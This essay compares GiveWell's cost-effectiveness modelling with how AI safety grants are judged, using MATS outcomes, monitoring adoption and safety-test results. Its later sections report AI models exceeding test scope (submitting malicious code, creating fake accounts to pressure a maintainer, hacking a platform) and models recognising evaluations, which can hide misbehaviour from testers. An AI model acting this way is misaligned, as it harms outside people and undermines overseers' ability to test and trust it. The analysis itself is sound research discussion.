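Pilots tend to be expensive for the number of people they help. In November 2024 GiveWell gave $480,501 to test in-line chlorination on ten water systems that Uduma, a French water company, runs in Mali. Almost 40% of the money was for surveys and technical advice. GiveWell's *Uduma — In-line Chlorination Pilot (November 2024)* estimates that chlorinating all of Uduma's water in Mali and Burkina Faso would be about 12x. GiveWell values the pilot mainly for the chance that it will lead to such a program, using the same reasoning as for a trial.

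Two staff members modeled the pilot, and one estimated 7x while the other estimated 18x. GiveWell used 7x as its main estimate, which was below its 10x bar at the time. It made the grant anyway, partly because it gave some weight to the higher estimate and partly because it hoped to learn things that weren't included in the model, such as whether water companies make good partners.

GiveWell has since funded many more pilots at once. GiveWell's *Safe Water Projects* reports that GiveWell chose 13 projects from more than 200 applications, for about $16 million in total. By January 2026 it had added five more for $3.7 million, making 18 grants to 12 partners in six African countries. The projects range in size from ten chlorination devices to more than 500, and some serve refugee camps. One partner will compare imported devices with ones made at a local vocational school.

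For nearly all of the first 13 projects, GiveWell made one estimate for the pilot and another for a larger program afterwards. Some projects looked good from the start, while others would reach the bar only if they grew. GiveWell expects the first group to provide 2.8 million people with the equivalent of a year of safe water and to avert more than 2,000 deaths, at a cost of up to $8,000 per death averted, while an 8x program that only prevented young children's deaths from malaria could cost about $4,800 per death averted. The pilots have other benefits, but much of the case for them depends on the larger programs that could follow. GiveWell thinks there could be more than $100 million of good opportunities in these countries.

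A year of safe water costs from about $3 per person in one Nigerian pilot to $12 in Burkina Faso. Surveyors will measure chlorine and contamination before and after each project, and GiveWell is looking for reliable ways to count users. It expects some pilots to fail. No pilot is large enough to measure the effect on deaths, so GiveWell will still have to infer that effect from earlier trials, unless the large mortality trial it hopes to fund goes ahead.

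GiveWell sometimes pays for an even earlier stage. GiveWell's *J-PAL Africa — Chlorine Vouchers Scoping Grant (October 2024)* explains a grant of about $470,000 to interest governments in giving parents vouchers for free chlorine. Several things have to go right before any child benefits:

| Step | GiveWell's estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the target population in countries whose governments want a pilot | 19% |
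| Chance that GiveWell then funds the pilot | 52% |
| Chance that the pilot doesn't fail | 90% |
| Chance that GiveWell then funds a full program | 42% |
| Share of the target population that a full program reaches | about 4% |

The result was still 19x, because GiveWell thought vouchers would be 17x in these countries, compared with 9.6x for its alternatives, and could use about $11 million a year. Small errors in these estimates compound. If the 19%, 52% and 42% were each a fifth lower, the result would fall to about 12x, even after counting the money GiveWell would save by funding fewer pilots. GiveWell called the 19x extremely rough and gave more weight to other reasons, such as the experience of the economist Pascaline Dupas, who led the two trials of vouchers and would lead this project.

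### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

| Grant | Based at least partly on measurement | Mostly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide bans | Pesticide deaths in many countries; how deadly each product is | Chance of a ban; years gained; harm to farming |
| Malawi trial | Cost of saving a life through existing malaria programs | Chance of changing a decision; money moved; gain per dollar |
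| Chlorination in Mali | Child mortality (2.1% a year); share of people already treating their water (11%); effect of chlorine in trials | Cost at scale; future number of users; what other funders would do |
| Chlorine vouchers | Effect of vouchers on chlorine use in two trials; child mortality | Government interest; chances that GiveWell funds a pilot and a full program |

Researchers mostly rely on judgment to estimate whether something will happen, and on measurements to estimate how much good it would do if it did. But the measurements have gaps, which researchers also have to fill with estimates. For example, they have no data on pesticide suicides for countries with about 30% of the world's people, so they use regional averages.

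Each of these models also ends in an outcome that GiveWell can already value. A ban prevents deaths from a cause that many countries count, and GiveWell has a moral weight for each death. A trial or a pilot leads to a program that prevents malaria or makes water safer, and GiveWell has estimated how many lives such programs save per dollar. Someone who thinks China is only 10% likely to ban the pesticides can change that one number and keep the rest of the model. That would be much harder if nobody knew how many people the pesticides kill, and funders of AI safety work usually lack any comparable count.

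### How earlier grants turned out

GiveWell first funded the pesticide center in 2017, with $1.3 million. Two staff members put the chance of a significant ban in Nepal at 33% and 55%. They put the chance of a national ban in India at 5% and 10%, and of a ban in at least one Indian state at 15% and 35%. Nepal banned the two products that caused the most pesticide suicides, and neither of the Indian bans happened. One success in three is about what the more optimistic forecaster expected, though three related forecasts are a very small test.

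GiveWell was 95% confident that Nepal would not have acted without the center, partly because a Nepali official said that nobody there had known which products were responsible. The cause of a policy change is usually less clear. GiveWell noted in 2018 that several groups are usually involved, which makes it hard to know who caused the change. GiveWell estimated that the bans would prevent about 380 deaths a year, which comes to about 3,400 over nine years, at $380 per death prevented. It put the grant at 44x. Coefficient Giving has given the center more than $20 million in total.

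The bans may not have reduced deaths as much as expected. The 380 would be a fall of roughly 30% in Nepal's pesticide suicides, but in 2017 one of the forecasters gave only a 20% chance that a ban would reduce them by more than 15% within three years. Counting deaths can in principle show how large the fall was, but it may take a long time. GiveWell's *A conversation with Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, May 19, 2021* (2021) records that an earlier Nepali ban, in 2006, took about ten years to show up in suicide rates.

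New Incentives is the most successful of the new programs GiveWell helped develop. It first paid women to give birth in health facilities. Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives — Exit Grant and Immunizations Pilot*, a copy of an old grant record, lists $205,024 to close that program and $163,563 to try payments for vaccination instead. GiveWell later spent $4 million on a randomized trial in Nigeria. According to Brown, the effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess. GiveWell has directed more than $140 million to the program since 2020.

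New evidence lowered GiveWell's estimate for No Lean Season, a program that encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for seasonal jobs. In earlier trials it had raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points, but a larger trial found no effect in 2017 and an increase of 12 points in 2018. The new results roughly halved the program's estimated cost-effectiveness and put it below GiveWell's bar. GiveWell had contributed $250,000 to the trial, and Brown says that without it GiveWell would probably have given the program $5 million a year. If that money instead went to programs twice as good, the gain in the first year was worth many times GiveWell's contribution.

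Brown chose these two cases to show that research can change decisions, so they don't show how often it does. More evidence should come from the 18 grants, worth about $39 million, that GiveWell made in 2025 specifically to inform later decisions. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* reports early results from two studies. In Bauchi, Nigeria, 3,000 distributors carrying a cheap treatment for diarrhea reached about 80% of households with young children, and more families used the treatment. GiveWell is considering a larger program. In India, a survey of who eats Fortify Health's iron-enriched flour helped GiveWell decide to renew the group's funding.

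The results of a past grant are harder to assess when it paid for advice to a government. GiveWell gave a total of $13 million to Results for Development's pneumonia program in Tanzania, and the government has since taken over paying for the medicine. But GiveWell is less confident in its lookback on this program than in its other lookbacks, and it now examines more closely which obstacle an adviser is supposed to remove.

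### Whether these estimates belong on one scale

The voucher grant is not necessarily a better choice than nets in the DRC, even though its estimate is 19x and the estimate for nets is 16x. The 16x is based on decades of trials and on deaths measured after similar campaigns, while the 19x depends on guesses about what governments will want. Noisy estimates are also more likely to exceed a funding threshold by chance, and GiveWell says its estimates of a program's cost-effectiveness tend to fall as it learns more.

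GiveWell wrote that its pesticide estimate contained less information than those for its Top Charities and was hard to compare with them. It built the model mainly to make its assumptions explicit, and thought the grant would be more cost-effective than the Top Charities even if the estimate was far off. That is a good argument for a grant estimated at 52x, because the estimate would have to be more than eight times too high for the grant to miss today's 6x bar. The argument is much weaker for the Mali pilot, where one colleague's estimate was above the bar and another's was below it.

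GiveWell relies on judgment as well as the model in closer cases. It has held back on funding seasonal malaria medicine in eastern and southern Africa, even in places where it looks slightly more cost-effective than the bar, because it worries about drug resistance. The spreadsheet already includes a discount for resistance, but Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, said of such figures that staff "don't really know what they should be." This caution seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't predict from the published number whether GiveWell will fund a program.

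Programs backed by trials can also perform very differently from their forecasts. Alex Cohen of GiveWell recalled that New Incentives was close to the funding bar when GiveWell first considered it, and it turned out to be twice as good as expected. So the two kinds of estimate differ only in degree. The argument that the All Grants Fund does best in aggregate also depends on errors being largely independent, since otherwise they don't cancel out across many grants. If GiveWell is generally too hopeful about governments or pilots, funding more of them won't cancel out that error.

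GiveWell can test for that kind of optimism by recording its guesses in advance and comparing them with the results. For the voucher grant, its staff put the chance of funding at least one pilot by July 2027 at 65%, and at least two at 17.5%. Its past forecasts include two about funding the chlorination mortality trial that turned out to be wrong.

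## Which steps need a track record, and what AI safety grants lack

GiveWell's estimates for policy and research already depend on guesses about what governments and funders will do. Estimating the value of a grant meant to reduce risks from advanced AI also requires guessing how likely a catastrophe is and how much the grant would change that likelihood. The grant's costs are about as easy to estimate as the costs of mosquito nets.

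### What AI safety grants pay for

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its recent grants include:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
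|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organization for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Research on limiting the harm that untrustworthy AI systems can do |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Public data and tests that track what AI can do |
| An institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Getting top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

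Other grants pay for training. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the program that became MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. *Request for Proposals*, a call for policy work that closed in January 2026, offered grants typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year.

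These grants can prevent a catastrophe only indirectly. For a research grant to do so, for example, the research has to produce a method that works, an AI company has to adopt it, and the method has to stop a system that would otherwise have caused a disaster.

### The steps of the model

A track record here means measured outcomes from earlier instances of the same kind of activity.

| Step | Does it need a track record? | What GiveWell uses | What exists for AI safety |
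|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Yes | Surveys and models of deaths by cause | Forecasts and expert opinion, but no past cases |
| Effect | Yes | Randomized trials, or comparisons before and after a change | Experiments on AI models, but none that measures catastrophes |
| New setting | Yes, from at least one other place | Local data on disease and other conditions | Results from today's models, which may not hold for later ones |
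| Delivery | A short one is enough | Monitoring and household surveys | Counts of papers, tools, trainees and their later jobs |
| Cost | A short one is enough | Charities' accounts | Budgets for salaries and computing |
| Other funders | It helps | Funders' budgets and plans, plus judgment | Much the same |
| Moral weights | No | Surveys and value judgments | The same weights, but no agreed value for future generations |
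| Later correction | Yes | Lookbacks and new studies | Checks on intermediate results |

Estimating costs is the easiest step. Redwood's new funding comes to about $35 million a year, and a funder can ask how much of that goes to staff and how much to computing. Past spending may be a poor guide because Coefficient Giving is urging some grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing, but a funder can see those changes in a budget. The cost per catastrophe averted also depends on the grant's effect, which a budget can't show.

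A funder can also check whether a grantee delivered what it promised. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. An outside survey could check that figure, as one did for the chlorine dispensers, with disappointing results. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of the people it accepts would probably have found work in the field anyway.

GiveWell predicts other funders' behavior from their budgets and plans, and an AI safety funder can do the same. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists rough figures for 11 funders, which total about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's share falls from over 70% to about 56%. The other funders expect to give about $780 million in 2026, up from roughly $150 million, so somebody else would presumably be more likely than before to pay for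 a good project.

These forecasts are difficult too. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the money depends on the value of AI companies, so a crash could shrink many funders' budgets at once. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger says that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That is plausible, but GiveWell asks the narrower question of what would happen if one funder withheld one grant.

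Moral weights need no track record because they are value judgments. GiveWell's weights could be applied to the death of everyone alive today, but they don't cover people who would then never be born. GiveWell also discounts future income at 4% a year. At that rate, a benefit a century from now counts for only 2% of its full value. Whether the rate should apply to future lives is a philosophical question that data on past grants can't answer.

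### Why burden and effect are different

Researchers can count malaria deaths, though imperfectly, because malaria kills children every year. No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that AI safety funders hope to prevent. The lack of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 10% a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would still have been about 66%. AI systems have also changed so much since then that the early years are a poor guide to later ones.

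A grant's effect is at least as hard to estimate. A trial needs a comparison group, but a global catastrophe would strike everyone. Researchers can run controlled experiments on AI models, for instance to see how often a monitoring method catches bad behavior. But a cost-effectiveness model requires an estimate of how much the chance of catastrophe falls when monitoring improves, and no experiment has measured that.

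GiveWell's discounts and its adjustments for new settings both need a measured effect to start from. GiveWell can keep 13% of the published income gain from deworming, but nobody has published a measured reduction in catastrophes that it could discount in the same way. In the Bayesian formula for combining a study with a prior, a missing study gets a weight of zero, so the best estimate is the prior. A funder can choose a more cautious prior, but that would still be a guess.

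Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe over some period is 10%, and a large research program might have cut it to 9%. The chance of no catastrophe is then 91% if the program worked and 90% if it didn't. If the period passes without one, somebody who was 50% confident that the program worked should become 50.3% confident. A lookback could still show whether the researchers published their work and whether companies used it, but it would provide little evidence of whether the work had reduced the risk.

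### An illustrative $1 million grant

In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million, or a little under $800,000 on average. A grant of $1 million is therefore a realistic size for an example, although the other inputs below are invented. The calculation is:

expected deaths averted = people alive × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the grant removes

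Assume the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and each death averted is worth 86 units, GiveWell's weight for a forty-year-old. The chance of catastrophe and the share of that chance the grant would remove each span three powers of ten.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.01% | about 0.3% | 10% |
| Share of that chance removed | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 3 million | 1 in 100,000 |
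| Expected deaths averted | 0.008 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Cost per death averted | $125 million | $125,000 | $125 |
| Multiple of the benchmark | 0.0002x | 0.2x | 230x |

The high result is a million times the low one. GiveWell's range of 7x to 27x for nets in Uganda covers only the middle half of the possibilities, so the fair comparison is with the middle half for the AI grant. That runs from 0.03x to 1.7x if every power of ten within each input's range is equally likely and the two inputs are independent. The top of the AI grant's middle half is 57 times the bottom, compared with about 4 times for nets, even though the AI example has only two uncertain inputs and the net model has nine.

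GiveWell bases its decisions on the average, which here is 4.8x, not far below its funding bar of 6x. About 81% of that average comes from the one case in nine in which both inputs are in their highest power of ten, so the result depends mostly on where the modeler sets the upper limits. The average would be 36x if the grant could remove at most 1 in 10,000 of the risk, and 0.7x if it could remove at most 1 in a million. Nobody has data that would show which limit is right. Counting ten future people for every person alive today would raise every figure in the bottom row about elevenfold.

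The example also leaves out the possibility of harm. If there were a 30% chance that the grant would add as much risk as it would otherwise remove, the average would fall from 4.8x to 1.9x. This is a real concern in AI safety. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organization's past grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

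### How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated

GiveWell faced this problem as early as 2010, when readers asked about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, one reader wrote that the problem didn't suit GiveWell's standard method, and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky agreed. He would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were highly confident in the numbers, but he felt unable to put any lower limit on the institute's chance of success.

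Another reader, Nick Beckstead, replied that people can often be confident that a probability is at least some small number, even if they can't say exactly what it is. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, the same reduction as in the middle column above. If one counts only people alive today, that is worth about eight lives and would justify spending up to about $38,000 at GiveWell's current bar. Beckstead's argument avoids the need for an exact probability, but a funder still needs a reason to believe the lower limit.

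In 2012 Karnofsky published an assessment of the institute and declined to recommend it. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that were good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 experts had checked the design of such an AI, switching it on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them as they develop. Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool such as Google Maps, which only shows people their options. Karnofsky's third main objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen.

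GiveWell normally asked whether a charity was repeating something that had worked before. The institute was not, so Karnofsky felt he had to judge the general competence of its people, and he found little evidence of it. The institute had few impressive endorsements and few goals that anyone could measure it against. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute by 2012, accepted much of the criticism of its past competence. He now recommends AI grants at Coefficient Giving.

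Karnofsky rejected the argument that when the stakes are so high, even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation. But he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause and planned to investigate it further through GiveWell Labs, a division GiveWell set up in 2011 to consider any kind of giving. By 2014 the division was becoming "extremely different" from GiveWell's other work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy Project formerly GiveWell Labs*, which announced the division's new name.

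GiveWell and Open Philanthropy became separate organizations in June 2017. According to GiveWell, fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, left for Open Philanthropy, which bought the related assets for $2.65 million. Karnofsky (2017) explains in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that Open Philanthropy had stopped emphasizing programs with strong evidence and instead looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, meaning that extra money could help make progress on them. It was comfortable with debatable judgments, while GiveWell wanted to keep its reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work.

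### How Coefficient Giving chooses AI grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, does use cost-effectiveness models, but Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that they are most developed for global health. It may skip a full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model. It also accepts a high risk of failure if the possible gain is large enough. On its scale, a 10% chance of a 30,000x return is as good as a near-certain 3,000x. (Its multiples use a different unit from GiveWell's, and its bar was about 2,000x when it published this explanation.)

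For AI, Coefficient Giving's staff review proposals, renew grants to groups that have done well, and look for founders to start organizations they think should exist. Junior staff on the technical team write assessments of how important, neglected and tractable a project is, based partly on interviews with outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its money over work that looks useful in many possible futures.

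Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Tsimerman's institute got its $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. If further research can't produce measured outcomes, a long investigation is worth less than it would be for a health program. Coefficient Giving also thinks time may be short, because transformative AI may be only a few years away. Longer investigations would still help with the steps that investigators can check, such as costs and a group's past work.

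Staff time is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's AI grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars will usually sit unspent for another year. A commenter found this hard to believe and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups want money from other funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could do good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. So Coefficient Giving compares returns between AI grants, but relies heavily on its staff's judgment to do so.

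The difference also appears in how Coefficient Giving describes its successes. For global health, its 2026 letter estimates more than 100,000 lives saved. For AI, it reports that its early grants helped start the field and that grantees went on to do important research. Coefficient Giving cites GiveWell's relatively strong feedback as one reason for supporting it, and says useful evidence is harder to get in some of its other areas.

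### Whether a model would help anyway

GiveWell also funds policy and research, where it has to guess inputs such as how much sooner a law will pass. Coefficient Giving made similar guesses for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. It estimated the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it and then reduce lead in paint, and concluded that the project would lower the world's lead burden by 0.16%, a gain of about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000.

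These examples show that a funder can guess some of the steps. But the scanner estimate implies a total lead burden of about 14 million healthy years, which researchers can check against studies of people exposed to lead. An AI safety grant would need a guess for the total harm too. Even for more conventional grants, guesses can produce large disagreements. When GiveWell and Coefficient Giving compared their models in 2025, their estimates differed by about 11% on average for GiveWell's grants but roughly threefold for Coefficient Giving's, which include more policy and research.

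Another reply is that reasoning about mechanisms can set a limit on the effect, as it did for chlorinated water. If the whole field spends $1.8 billion in a year, an average $1 million grant can remove at most about 1/1,800 of the risk, even if the field's work that year removes all of it. This rules out, for example, the claim that a typical grant of that size removes 1% of the risk, because the whole field would then remove 1,800% of it. But the limit is 56 times the highest value in the example above, so it wouldn't change the estimate. It also applies only to the average grant, and an unusually good one could exceed it.

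GiveWell could set a tighter limit for chlorine because researchers had measured how much it reduces diarrhea and what causes child deaths. A tighter limit for AI would have to come from theory, and theories about AI have a mixed record. In 2012 Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was citing the rise of AI agents that write software, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days. A limit based on the expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool could have been far too low.

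The best argument for a rough model is that it shows what people disagree about. Two funders who reach different conclusions about the $1 million grant can find out whether they disagree about the chance of catastrophe, the share removed or the value of future generations. They can't use the model to settle who is right, and someone who already wants to make the grant can easily pick inputs that support it. The model is more useful for comparing two grants that target the same catastrophe, because the chance of that catastrophe cancels out. If one grant removes three times as much risk per dollar as the other, it is three times as cost-effective whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The funder still needs evidence about the share each grant removes, and it can't get this by counting catastrophes.

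## Substitute evidence proposed for AI safety grants

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant has averted, so funders look for something measurable that should change along with the risk. Such a proxy is useful only if somebody can measure it, the grant changes it, and changing it also changes the final outcome. As a formula:

effect on the outcome = effect of the grant on the proxy × effect of the proxy on the outcome

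For chlorinated water, researchers have measured both diarrhea (the proxy) and child deaths (the outcome). Based on the diarrhea results, GiveWell expected about 3% fewer child deaths. Later, trials in which researchers counted deaths suggested a reduction of 12% to 14%. If those trials are right, the proxy correctly indicated that chlorine saves lives but understated the effect about fourfold. Researchers found the gap only because they also counted deaths. For AI safety, nobody has measured the last term of the formula for any proxy.

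### Careers of the people trained

The training program MATS publishes more about its results than most AI safety groups do. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Another MATS announcement limits the 80% to people who finished before 2025. That restriction is sensible, since recent fellows may still be looking for work, but it means the two statements describe different groups.

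The success rate also depends on whether independent research counts as a job in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of early cohorts, found that 49% of respondents were working or interning in AI safety and another 29% were doing independent research, which would bring the rate to 78% if counted.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. According to an unsigned analysis of that survey, people with successful careers were more likely to answer, so the results should be treated as an upper limit on what the program achieved.

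Even a perfect survey couldn't show what the fellows would have done without MATS. In one early cohort, where fellows could choose more than one answer, half said they might have spent the summer on independent research anyway, and 41% said they might have worked at a tech company. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety and 60% would have done so without the program, it added only 20 percentage points, a quarter of the 80%.

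A job in AI safety may also do little to reduce the risk. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most powerful AI systems. A fellow who joins one of these companies may make its systems safer, free a colleague to make them more capable, or take a job that someone equally good would have filled.

### Papers and expert ratings

MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, which have over 7,400 citations. Citations are easy to count and hard for a single grantee to fake. They show that other researchers noticed the work, but some of those researchers may be using it to build more capable AI. For example, safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which companies then used to turn language models into commercial chatbots. A funder that counted citations would have recorded a huge success, although people still disagree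 about whether the method has made the world safer.

Expert ratings can take such effects into account. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 people applied to be mentors for the winter 2024–25 program and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. It wanted to choose among the mentor applicants using the opinions of experts with a range of views on their research directions.

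MATS has some data on whether ratings predict later results. Its fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another unsigned MATS analysis, compares these scores with mentors' ratings of the fellows and with whether the fellows published afterwards. A correlation of 1 would mean the two measures rank everyone in the same order, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

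| Cohort | Fellows compared | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with publishing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 to 76 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 98 to 100 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 86 to 87 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even a correlation of 0.23 means the reviewers' scores account for only about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The average correlation between reviewers' scores and publishing is close to zero, and with about 260 fellows in total, a true correlation much above 0.15 would be surprising.

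Reviewers may still be able to recognize good research despite this result. The fellows had already passed a demanding selection, so they probably differed from each other much less than the applicants did, which makes any correlation smaller. The most recent fellows have also had little time to publish. But funders face a similar problem when they choose between several strong proposals.

Applications don't predict much either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the same three cohorts. The 34% comes from 67 people and at least seven predictors. With that many people, seven random predictors would explain about 11% on average. According to an overview of the analyses by MATS (2026), a coding test predicted who got into the program but not how mentors rated them.

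Mentors' ratings may not be a very good measure themselves. They are meant to cover technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together. The overview suggests that mentors' general impression of each fellow influences every score.

Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied a larger group, 4,659 alumni of programs that train doctors to do research. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* reports that grades, test scores and other application data did not predict performance in the program or how much research people did later, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. The study includes only people who were admitted, and it doesn't test reviewers' opinions of research proposals. Still, it is a reason to doubt a funder who claims to know which of two good applicants will achieve more.

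### Adoption by companies and governments

A safety method can reduce risk only if somebody uses it, so adoption is closer to the final outcome than a paper is. One such method is using an AI model to monitor another and block harmful actions. This is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. A funder that supported early research on monitoring could reasonably count this adoption as progress.

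However, the same researchers have found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. Each monitor could therefore catch less even if more companies use them.

Outsiders may also overestimate how well a company has put a method into practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A funder that relied on public documents would have missed this.

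It is hard to decide who deserves credit for a law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company played "a key role" in SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Amodei also wrote that many others were involved. Several groups could truthfully say they played a key role, so several funders could each claim credit for the whole law. GiveWell dealt with this problem for pesticide bans by guessing how many years sooner a ban came because of the group it funded. A funder could do the same for SB 53, but would still need to know how much the law reduces the risk.

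### Results on safety tests

Safety tests measure how AI systems behave, and they have caught serious problems. In July 2026, AISI found that models had taken unauthorized actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

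Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models were off, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be different.

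Using such results to credit a grant is harder. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have changed how the models act, or they may have behaved well because they noticed they were being tested. A grant for research on training would deserve some credit in the first case but little or none in the second.

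The second explanation is a real possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in 0.4% of cases. In ordinary use, where it might never suspect a test, the rate could be 25 times as high.

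That example is close to a worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affects its models' behavior by examining their internal activity during its own behavior audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiled the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the suspicion seemed to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96%, which comes from a different test and includes cases where the suspicion changed nothing.

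cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, nobody can correct the test results for it. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic itself lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed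 the review, though METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

A low risk rating gives a funder little evidence that safety research has succeeded if the rating is low mainly because models still lack certain abilities. In that case, it would have been about as low without the research, and it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Evidence from public use can supplement laboratory tests. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, says METR would have been less confident about the model if the public had not already used it for weeks without major incidents. Incidents are easier to count than catastrophes, and some involve the kind of behavior safety researchers worry about. But their number also depends on how many people use AI, what they use it for, and how closely people look for incidents.

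### Converting people into researcher-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published models that tried to put several kinds of training and outreach on one scale. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, plus a workshop and a social event at a big machine learning conference. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers an undergraduate course, a university group, research stipends and a fellowship. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. A simplified version of the calculation is:

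researcher-years gained = participants × extra share who go into research × years they stay × quality of their work

Suppose a course costs $300,000 and has 30 students, and 20% of them go into AI safety research because of it. They stay for five years on average, and each year of their work is worth half a year of an experienced researcher's work. The course then produces 15 researcher-years, or 50 researcher-years per $1 million. If only 5% of the students go into research because of the course, it produces 12.5 researcher-years per $1 million.

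The main advantage of this approach is that it lets a funder compare similar programs without knowing how much risk a researcher-year removes, because that number cancels out. The funder can't use the same model to compare the course with a campaign for a new law or with mosquito nets.

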